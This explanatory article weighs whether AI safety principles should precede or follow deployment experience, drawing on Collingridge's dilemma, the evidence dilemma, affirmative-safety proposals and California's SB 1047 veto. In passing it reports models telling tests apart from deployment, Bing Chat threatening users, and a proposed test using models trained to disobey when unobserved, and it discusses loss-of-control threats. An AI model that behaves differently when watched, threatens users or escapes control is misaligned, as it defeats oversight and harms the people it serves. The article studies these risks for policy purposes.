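# When to set high-level safety principles for AI: before or after deployment experience

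## What safety principles and deployment experience are, and why their order is disputed

A high-level safety principle for artificial intelligence is a general requirement on what the people who build or use AI systems must achieve, such as keeping the risk of a disaster below a stated level, without specifying how. Deployment experience is what people learn from real use of the systems, including from incidents, near misses, and long periods in which nothing goes wrong. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which should come first. Some want principles in place before the most capable systems are in wide use, because a few kinds of failure might leave no chance to correct them. Others want to see first which risks prove real and which safeguards work, because lawmakers who lack that knowledge may write requirements that target the wrong thing and are hard to remove. The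 problem predates AI, and the British scholar David Collingridge gave it its standard form in 1980, with nuclear power and cars in mind.

### Principles, rules and thresholds

A lawmaker might worry that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide variety of tasks) will help somebody break into computer systems. The lawmaker could set a principle that no developer may release a model that materially helps an attacker. The developer then has to work out what "materially" means for its own model and how to comply. The lawmaker could instead write a rule requiring the developer to run a named hacking test under a fixed protocol before release and file the score. Or the lawmaker could set a capability threshold, with requirements that apply only to models that reach it. For example, if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help, the developer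 must vet users and monitor their requests before giving anyone outside the company access. An if-then commitment is a promise to take such a step if such a capability appears.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, illustrate the difference between rules and principles with speed limits. A motorway limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, which a driver can check against the speedometer, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, which somebody has to judge case by case. They also point out that policymakers settle the content of a rule when they draft it, while companies settle the content of a principle later, when they interpret it and act. So a government that adopts a principle early has put off part of the decision. Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, and they expect the right level of detail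 to differ between requirements and to change over time.

A safety principle can be precise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates this with a hypothetical skydiving law that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't specify whether a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it. A comparable principle for AI might cap a model's marginal risk, meaning how much it raises a moderately skilled attacker's chance of success beyond what existing tools already allow. The cap would be a number, but nobody has an instrument to measure marginal risk.

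Partly for this reason, legislators have often relied on something they can count. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) used 10<sup>26</sup>. These are thresholds on computing power rather than capability. Schuett and colleagues point out that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn only a proxy for risk. They see such a threshold as a first filter to identify developers who must then assess their models properly.

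### What counts as experience

Suppose the hacking-capable model is now on the market. If police catch a gang that used it to write malware, that is an incident. If a customer uses it to produce a working attack on a hospital network, but turns out to be a security tester hired by the hospital, that is a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and that provides information about the risk. A year in which nobody traces a break-in to the model also counts as experience, but it is the hardest kind to interpret, because break-ins may have gone unnoticed or not been connected with the model.

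Laboratory tests, even good ones, do not count as deployment experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so tests could miss a dangerous capability. Both findings make real use more informative relative to tests. They also mean that a developer who waits for experience before setting principles is partly using the public to find out what the tests missed.

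How much experience exists depends on the risk. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity as now robust. For risks that may come with future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Waiting for more experience would therefore provide better statistics on fraud, but with a loss of control over AI systems, the experience itself might be a catastrophe.

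People who favour learning from use often ask that regulation be "risk-informed", a term from the nuclear industry. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the older approach to regulating that industry was to ask what can go wrong and what the consequences are. The agency now also asks how likely a failure is and what performance is needed. For reactors, the likelihood comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of many separate failures into an estimate for the whole accident. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999), a memorandum from February 1999, records the commission's approval of a white paper on the terms. The paper's definition of "risk-informed" makes risk estimates one input alongside engineering judgement, safety margins, layered defences and performance history.

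A legislature can choose a tolerable level of risk before there is any operating record, because that choice is largely about values. But showing that a particular model meets that level requires an estimate of how likely harm is, and a record of use is one of the main things that make such an estimate believable.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and he argued that this seldom happens. Early on, people know too little to justify control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

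Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have changed the design and use of cars quite easily, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Collingridge called this half of the dilemma the "prediction horn". Today everyone can list the harms, but change is very hard, which he called the "control horn".

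The power to control a technology declines for at least two reasons. According to Croy, Collingridge's reason was interdependence: other technologies develop around the first, so changing one means changing many. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on politics, because groups form around a technology and have a stake in its continuing. Both reasons seem plausible for AI. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around a model will find it expensive to switch off, and will also lobby to keep it.

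Writers on AI policy often cite the dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents it alongside the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. A book review, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), applies it to the question of when to act. But people often cite Collingridge for the problem and leave out his answer, as Genus and Stirling complain. He thought good forecasts early in a technology's life were out of reach, but he did not conclude that control was hopeless. He argued that people should favour decisions they can correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage and cost little to undo. He called this corrigibility, and saw keeping options open as another description of it.

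The advice supports arguments on both sides of the AI dispute. It counts against a detailed statute that would take ten years to amend, and also against releasing a model in a form that nobody can take back. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Croy points out a flaw in the advice to choose the most correctable path. Corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. Croy responds that prediction is a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and many technologies have consequences that are partly predictable.

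The record since 1980 supports Croy here, at least as *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents it. Industrial countries have controlled many risks of new technologies, especially where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with exhaust fumes. They have had more trouble where the mechanism of harm was also new, where the risk depended on how people responded, or where the capability was diffuse and ill-defined. General-purpose AI looks much like that last case, but not in every respect. Computer intrusion has a long history, unlike harm from a model that pursues its own ends. A model that speeds up intrusion does so through stolen passwords and unpatched software, which defenders already understand.

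### The evidence dilemma

Governments now quote a more recent version of the problem, which the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) called the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks without a large body of evidence. Acting early may lead to measures that turn out ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and may even make mitigation impossible after a sudden leap in capability.

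The report's own production illustrates this. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that showed a breakthrough in abstract reasoning. Bengio said he had until recently thought such a breakthrough was out of reach. When the results came out, there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world.

The second edition, published on 3 February 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, kept the dilemma but expanded the risks of acting too early. In the 2025 edition, the risk was mostly wasted effort. Bengio and colleagues now warned that acting too early can also entrench ineffective interventions or introduce harmful ones. Whether or not they intended the shift, the new wording makes lock-in, where an early choice becomes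 too difficult to change, a risk of acting too early as well as too late, because a society can get stuck with a bad law as well as a bad technology.

The evidence dilemma also differs somewhat from Collingridge's. In his example of the car, society finds out about the smog and can still act, though slowly and at great expense. With AI, in the worst case, society finds out about the danger by suffering the harm.

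Bengio mentioned two kinds of arrangement that might make the choice less stark. The first triggers safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and the second requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release. They differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody can tell whether a model would help an attacker, the first allows the release and the second blocks it. Developers have sometimes taken a middle course. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

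Much of the disagreement is about whether people can learn from AI failures before the damage is irreparable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) presents both positions without choosing between them. On one view, AI oversight can mature as nuclear regulation did when regulators revised their requirements after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, because most AI failures so far are visible and can be repaired. On the other view, nobody gets a second attempt once an AI system has escaped human control. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that, contrary to the usual intuition, the case for strong intervention may weaken as information improves if harms cascade through connected systems, because by then the intervention may no longer work.

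### Stating a principle, making it binding, making it specific

Deciding when to set safety principles involves three separate questions. The first is when to state a principle, which means saying publicly what AI developers must achieve. The second is when to make it binding, so that a company that falls short faces a penalty or has to withdraw its product. The third is when to make it specific, with named tests, numbers and deadlines.

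A safety principle can be stated, made binding and spelled out in detail at different times. A parliament could declare this year that no model may materially help an attacker, attach fines two years later, and name the test only once security researchers agree on a good one. Schuett and colleagues recommend roughly this approach of binding early and specifying later. Detail can also come before legal force. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable, and most such efforts remained voluntary.

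Each step also needs a different amount of evidence. To state the attacker principle, a government needs little more than a credible account of how the harm could happen. To bind companies to it, a government should have some reason to think the risk justifies the cost of compliance. Even a loosely worded duty carries that cost, and Schuett and colleagues grant that principles give developers less certainty than rules do and are more expensive to enforce. To name a test, the government has to know that the test measures the right thing, which the evaluation gap currently makes doubtful. The worry about entrenching bad interventions is therefore strongest at this last step and much weaker for a bare statement of aims.

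Statements of aims already exist in quantity. Three of the best known are:

- January 2017: the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference in California that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, held for AI researchers. One of them asks that AI systems be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime.
- May 2019: the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which governments adopted as a recommendation. They call for AI that is robust, secure and safe.
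- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks.

None of these has the force of law, so the current dispute is mostly about binding principles. The EU's AI Act, passed in the same month as the Seoul summit, requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to require such practices by law.

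## The case for setting principles early

People who want binding principles before AI has a long record of use make five main arguments. One is about irreversible harm. The other four are about ordinary features of technology, evidence, politics and business, and someone who finds AI catastrophe far-fetched could accept all four.

### Harm that leaves no second attempt

Learning from mistakes works when people survive the mistake and can still change course. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that some AI failures may not allow this. In their schematic formula, risk grows with the severity of a hazard and people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and is divided by their ability to cope. After a chemical leak, a town can evacuate and treat the injured. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, which would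 make the risk limitless. Most products can be made reliable enough that the remaining failures are tolerable, but Hendrycks and Mazeika think no level of reliability short of perfect is enough when a single failure would permanently end humanity's prospects.

If the first serious AI failure would leave no chance of recovery, people could not apply its lessons afterward, so any requirement that might prevent it has to exist beforehand. This argument doesn't depend on the risk being limitless. Taken literally, a limitless risk would justify spending everything on preventing it, whether it came from AI or asteroids.

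Lesser harms can also call for action before there is much evidence, if they spread from one connected system to another. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares such harms to pandemics, in which lockdowns and border closures do most good early, when officials know least about the disease. If many firms used the same flawed tool to trade shares automatically, for example, a regulator might have to step in before most of the damage had happened.

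The usual objection is that nobody should regulate based on speculation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made roughly this argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), calling estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

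Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes a broader view of evidence, counting simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases as well as observed harms. It gives the example that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great harm.

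The example is less helpful than it looks, because physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory of what happens inside the bomb, and nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system would escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good case against putting much trust in any particular estimate. But the lack of past data doesn't make waiting safe, since a disaster that can happen only once leaves no past data whether it is likely or not. The argument from irreversible harm justifies having some requirement in place early, though it can't settle how much a society should give up for the protection.

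### What early choices lock in

The California report's main historical case is the internet, which the US Department of Defense built for a small community of users who trusted one another. Its designers assumed that computers mostly acted in isolation. Academics saw the danger by 1976, when an article in *ACM Computing Surveys* documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security.

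In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, wrote a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself beyond his control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the weaknesses his program had exploited remained. By 2002 the internet had become commercial, and any change to its foundations had to suit service providers, copyright holders, governments and ordinary users. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws had in effect become locked in. They cite an estimate that consumers now lose between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP a year.

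This resembles Collingridge's story of the car, except that experts did foresee the trouble. Governments had no reason to act on the warning in 1976, and after 1988 they still responded to single incidents and left the structure alone. So the case is at least as much about ignoring evidence as about acting without it. The case is also incomplete, because the GDP figure measures losses, and nobody knows what share of them a safer design would have prevented or what that design would have cost. Bommasani and colleagues grant that the same early choices made the benefits of a global network possible. The experts who gave the 1976 warning also thought that most operating systems of the time were too complex and disorganised to secure easily, so a principle that networks must be secure would have been right in 1976 but impossible to meet for some years.

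Hendrycks and Mazeika also use the internet as a warning. They cite a report for the Department of Defense that drew on several technologies and estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. Adding safety features late costs more. Sometimes it is impossible, and the developer has to choose between releasing an unsafe product and releasing nothing.

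That report, *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, dates from 1984. An air force may fly the same airframe for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months and can revisit many "early" decisions each time. Bommasani and colleagues also mention that AI is easier to govern than the internet was because developers can test a system in isolation and have more control over how people use it. The comparison seems strongest for whatever outlasts a single model. If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) start dealing with one another across networks, the conventions for how they identify themselves and what they may do on somebody's behalf could become as hard to change as internet protocols.

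The best objection is that laws can also be hard to change once they are in place, though this mainly applies to detailed rules. If Congress had prescribed a particular encryption method in 1976, American networks might have been stuck with it long after attackers learned to break it. But a principle that messages must be hard to read or alter in transit would still make sense today. Lock-in is therefore a reason to settle the aim early but be careful about prescribing the method.

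### Who produces the evidence

The case for waiting depends on evidence arriving and being roughly representative. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt both. They call evidence indispensable, but argue that a government which demands too much of it before acting will systematically overlook certain risks and may also make the missing information harder to get.

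One reason to set principles early is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that occasionally turned aggressive and threatened its users. Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft fixed the problem, but it never published an account of the technical and organisational choices behind it, so outside researchers learned little from a public failure. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report design flaws by email, because an opposing lawyer may read the message to a jury. A company with no duty to document dangers therefore has a reason not to write them down.

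Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily find and train away a model's openly hostile statements about a group, but the same models still express subtler prejudices through the words and ideas they associate with different people. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many standard tests of whether a model is harmless mostly measured how capable it was. A government that relied on such scores could mistake progress in capability for progress in safety.

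Past experience doesn't include failures that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues, the earlier successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The example only partly supports their argument, because the warnings were also a form of experience, and someone who had studied them instead of counting successful missions would have learned a great deal.

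AI researchers are a further source of bias. They are richer than most of humanity and come from a handful of countries, so they may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. One study that Casper and colleagues cite found that performance values far outnumbered user rights and ethical principles in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. Industry also pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. In another study, a large majority of computer science academics had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

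Casper and colleagues see a precedent in tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation. They black out the subjects of three quotations that call for caution before acting and ask readers who said them. The quotations are hard to tell apart, though one comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against California's AI bill.

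The California report gives a fuller history of the tobacco and oil industries. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. In 1954 tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet that smoking might be hazardous. The oil industry also had early evidence of harm. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and Exxon's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy. The industry publicly called such projections speculative.

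Industries have used calls for evidence as a delaying tactic, but that doesn't mean everyone who calls for evidence is stalling. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer, which is why asking for more proof looks so bad in retrospect. People still disagree about whether comparable evidence exists for the worst AI risks. AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it is hard to imagine a tobacco executive of the 1950s doing anything similar. Commercial bias might even lead AI companies to overstate the risks, since a company can profit from exaggerating how powerful its product is. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they do not attribute the motives of oil and tobacco firms to AI developers.

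Casper and colleagues also accuse some of their opponents of not disclosing conflicts of interest. In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of firms such as Databricks and Together.ai, which AI regulation might affect. In October 2024, before Casper and colleagues published, the seventeen added a disclaimer acknowledging that several of them had unlisted affiliations and saying that the article reflected only their personal views. They did not name the firms, so Casper and colleagues still regard the conflicts as undisclosed.

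The complaint about disclosure seems fair, because policymakers would want to know who employs their advisers, but it is weak evidence that the advice is wrong. The two sides are also closer than the complaint implies. Five of the seventeen, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, later worked on the California report, which urges governments to improve transparency now, even where the causes of harm are not fully established. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for his comments and warn readers against treating the other side as a single group.

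Someone who favours waiting could reply that biased evidence is a reason to collect better evidence, and that a principle written today would come from the same researchers and companies and carry the same biases into law. Casper and colleagues partly accept this. They allow that limited understanding can justify delaying restrictions on what developers may do with their systems, and they want governments to begin with measures that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reports. So their argument strongly supports an early duty to disclose, but supports an early limit on risk much less.

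### Rules written after a shock

A government that postpones the decision may end up making it in the week after a disaster. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *Failing the Future* (April 2026) that this would produce bad law. He is addressing "accelerationists", who want AI to develop fast and have mostly tried to stop laws from passing. He shares some of their aims, and two weeks earlier he had called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*.

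Leicht thinks every month of successful delay makes the eventual law worse. The most immediate problem is the 2028 US presidential election, in which candidates on the left and right flanks will campaign against AI and moderates who have passed nothing will have no record to defend. Meanwhile, the least careful companies can release harmful products, which turns the public further against the whole industry. Leicht estimates that capabilities become widely available about nine months after the most advanced models first have them, so he finds it plausible that serious misuse will occur before the election. Over the longer run, people who insist that no law is needed cannot also propose a good one, so other people will have written the drafts available when legislators finally act.

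James Pethokoukis, a commentator who favours rapid technological progress, discussed the essay in *Regulate AI now—or else?*, in his newsletter *Faster, Please!* He accepted that the polls were poor and the pressure for regulation was real, but thought there was also a case for keeping calm. He returned to the subject the following month, after an Anthropic model called Mythos had alarmed officials with its ability to find software flaws. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that Mythos had changed the political debate but not the right answer, and he objected to approving AI models the way the US government approves medicines.

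Pethokoukis (2026) made his most damaging point against Leicht in August, in *FP! Week In Review #43*, where he explained why he had long doubted that government would do much to delay AI. He cited the failure to regulate social media, the size of AI's benefits, political polarisation, the Trump administration's inability to manage a major effort of this kind, and competition with China. If he is right, no harsh law is coming, and the industry does not need to head one off with a mild one. By then, however, Pethokoukis was less certain, and the article he was introducing was titled "Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown".

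The response to Mythos is a small test of both views. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described an industry that had to submit its models for government review before wide release, much as it had under President Biden. According to the newsletter Nonzero, Trump was due to sign an order on such reviews the same month. People in the industry resisted it even though it would have made participation voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

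The government improvised with powers that Congress had created for other purposes, although Pethokoukis's reasons might have led one to predict that it would do nothing. The results were brief and opaque, and they were not the populist crackdown that Leicht expects, which may still come. They support a more modest version of Leicht's argument, in which officials who have no agreed principle when a shock arrives use whatever powers are available.

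A government could have a good draft ready and pass it only when events show that it is needed, but somebody has to decide when that moment has come. Hendrycks and Mazeika give this plan some support. They want researchers to have safety methods ready for a crisis, and they quote the economist Milton Friedman, who said that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". In *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?*, Peter Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, writes that some writers he admires agree that AI could cause large-scale disasters and that narrow laws against those disasters are necessary, but oppose the narrow laws that legislators actually propose. If enough people do this, the draft will not be passed until a disaster happens.

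Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the "regulatory debt" that builds up over decades when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones that suit the new technology. The term is based on "technical debt", which programmers take on when they use shortcuts to meet a deadline and make every later change to the code harder. Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a US government committee proposed a short code: there should be no secret databases, people should be able to see and correct their own records, and organisations should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied the act only to federal agencies. Narrow laws followed, often after a scandal. Congress passed one in 1988 to protect video rental records because a reporter had obtained the rental history of a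 Supreme Court nominee.

The privacy code is good evidence that an early principle can last. It predates the commercial internet by two decades, and it became the basis of data protection law around the world. In the United States it didn't bind companies because Congress chose not to apply it to them. But Ramzanali and Lenhart think that recent state laws on the largest AI developers also add to the debt, since those laws assume a capable federal regulator that doesn't exist. They therefore don't conclude that an early AI law is always better than none. Their remedy is a new expert agency with authority over safety testing, competition and data. Creating one would take far more work than agreeing on a principle, and the next shock could easily arrive first.

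### A standard that comes before the product

A company that has just finished an expensive model wants to sell it. If people decide what counts as safe enough at that point, they know they are also deciding whether the company recovers its money. Hendrycks and Mazeika list pressure from competitors and production targets among the causes of accidents, because it leads teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs. A few years earlier, nobody could have said which company a given standard would hurt, so the standard would have been easier to discuss on its merits.

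A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 suggests what can happen when a standard is set late. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's description of the leaked text, companies would have paid the evaluators who checked their models, and the government could have blocked a dangerous model only if it met a test so demanding that critics doubted the power would ever be used. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. People would have had less reason to suspect the motives of a company with no product to sell, even if it had written the same bill.

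Setting the standard first also helps people interpret later experience. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Seals had eroded on earlier flights, and the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the design did not allow for any erosion. Every damaged seal was therefore a warning, even though those flights looked like successes when judged only by their outcome. A developer with no prior standard can judge only by outcomes, and may count a year of near misses as a year of safe operation.

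Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, who quote Feynman's remarks, have worked out what an early principle for AI might look like. The regulator would name the kinds of disaster that matter and set the highest acceptable risk for each. A developer would then have to show that its activities kept the risk below that level before it could build or release an advanced system. The burden of proof is the important part. In many disputes over AI a critic has to show that a model is dangerous, whereas here the developer has to show that it is safe, and a mere absence of bad news would not be enough. Wasil and colleagues give some levels purely as illustrations:

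| Highest acceptable risk | Kind of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Extreme concentration of power; sudden economic shock from automation |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread increase in discrimination; misinformation that threatens democratic institutions |
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks that threaten national security; other major threats to national security; loss of control over AI systems |

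The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that it would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The AI figures, by contrast, have no time period. A 1 in 100,000 chance for each new model would permit far more danger than the same chance per decade for the whole industry, so a legislature would have to say which it meant.

A developer could make its case with several kinds of evidence. It could show how the model behaves under a wide range of inputs, including attempts to trick it. It could also show that its engineers understand the model's internal workings. To test that understanding, Wasil and colleagues suggest that examiners train some models to follow instructions honestly and others to disobey when they appear to be unobserved. The developer would see the models only in situations where they all behave alike, and would have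 to identify the dishonest ones by examining their internal workings. The developer could also offer a mathematical proof that the system stays within certain bounds. The regulator would assess the organisation too, including its protection against theft, its attitude to safety and its emergency plans.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that there were few examples of formal guarantees for the most advanced systems. The most serious objection follows from this lack of evidence. If nobody can demonstrate a risk below 1 in 100,000, the principle amounts to a ban, even if it was not meant as one. The regulator will then come under heavy pressure to accept weaker proof, and commercial need will have weakened the standard after all. Voluntary standards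 are even more vulnerable to this pressure, because a company can rewrite its own.

Wasil and colleagues answer that poor understanding of a system is itself a source of risk, so a developer who can't show that a potentially dangerous system is safe shouldn't be running it. They find some official support in the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets no acceptable levels of risk but advises developers to stop safely when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage them. The answer is consistent, but a regulator who had applied the illustrative figures strictly in 2024 would probably have kept every leading model off the market, including those that have since done no catastrophic harm.

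## The case for waiting for experience

People who favour waiting worry that a government will keep useful products off the market because of a danger that never arrives. Few of them oppose all government action. Many accept disclosure requirements, public research funding and laws against harms that have already appeared, but object to binding limits aimed at harms nobody has observed. They include academics, a Democratic governor, free-market writers and AI companies, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

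### A high standard of evidence for costly laws

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and Arora, called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" measures. They argued that a major law may do more harm than good if its drafters don't clearly understand the risk. They also complained that nobody had solid evidence for the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order.

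Advocates of waiting decide whether a risk deserves attention by looking at the marginal risk, which is how much an AI model adds to the risk that already exists. Suppose that 2 in 100 untrained people who tried to make a poison would succeed with a search engine, and 3 in 100 with an AI model. A law that restricted the model could prevent at most one success per hundred attempts. If the model added nothing, the law would impose a burden with no benefit, and the government would do better to guard the chemicals. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz whom Casper and colleagues quote, goes further and wants governments to keep to existing regulation until people understand the marginal risks, which he says are still mostly research questions and hypotheticals.

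The result of a marginal-risk test depends heavily on what the regulator compares the model with. If last year's models count as existing tools, a developer could pass every year with a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total increase over ten years might be large. The seventeen avoid this by comparing AI with technologies such as search engines. The test is also little help in assessing loss of control. Search engines don't pose that risk, so the marginal risk is the whole risk and no comparison is possible.

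The seventeen still wanted governments to act. They expected much more powerful and riskier models in the near future and wanted early-warning systems as soon as possible. They proposed a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Two officials who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier could still agree on what to do if it does. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments. A group of 20 scholars, including many of the seventeen, developed the argument in *Science* in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, they focused on how policymakers can help produce evidence now.

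Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they work. They accept that ignorance can justify delaying substantive regulation. Ignorance about a food additive, for example, may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require a label. They defend computing thresholds in the same way. A threshold used as the basis for a ban would need careful study, but if it only determines who must register a model with the government, the worst result of setting it wrongly is that some companies register unnecessarily.

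They also find the seventeen's milestones too vague to guide anyone. The first is a taxonomy of AI risks, but a public database called the AI Risk Repository already offered one before the article came out, and it's unclear what further work would meet the milestone. This seems the more damaging criticism. A high standard of evidence is reasonable if people can tell when they have met it, but otherwise it can postpone a law indefinitely. The seventeen themselves suggest a registry of capable models, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether to set a binding limit on the risk itself. Whether such a limit is "highly committal" probably depends on how much detail the legislature puts into it.

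### The veto of SB 1047

The argument's largest practical test was California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed a way to turn off models under their direct control, and the attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The law firm Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists Anthropic, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety as supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi as opponents.

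Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's criteria for what to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also applied regardless of whether a model was used for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting, so even the most basic functions of a large system would have had to meet stringent standards. He wanted a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means evidence about how capabilities are developing.

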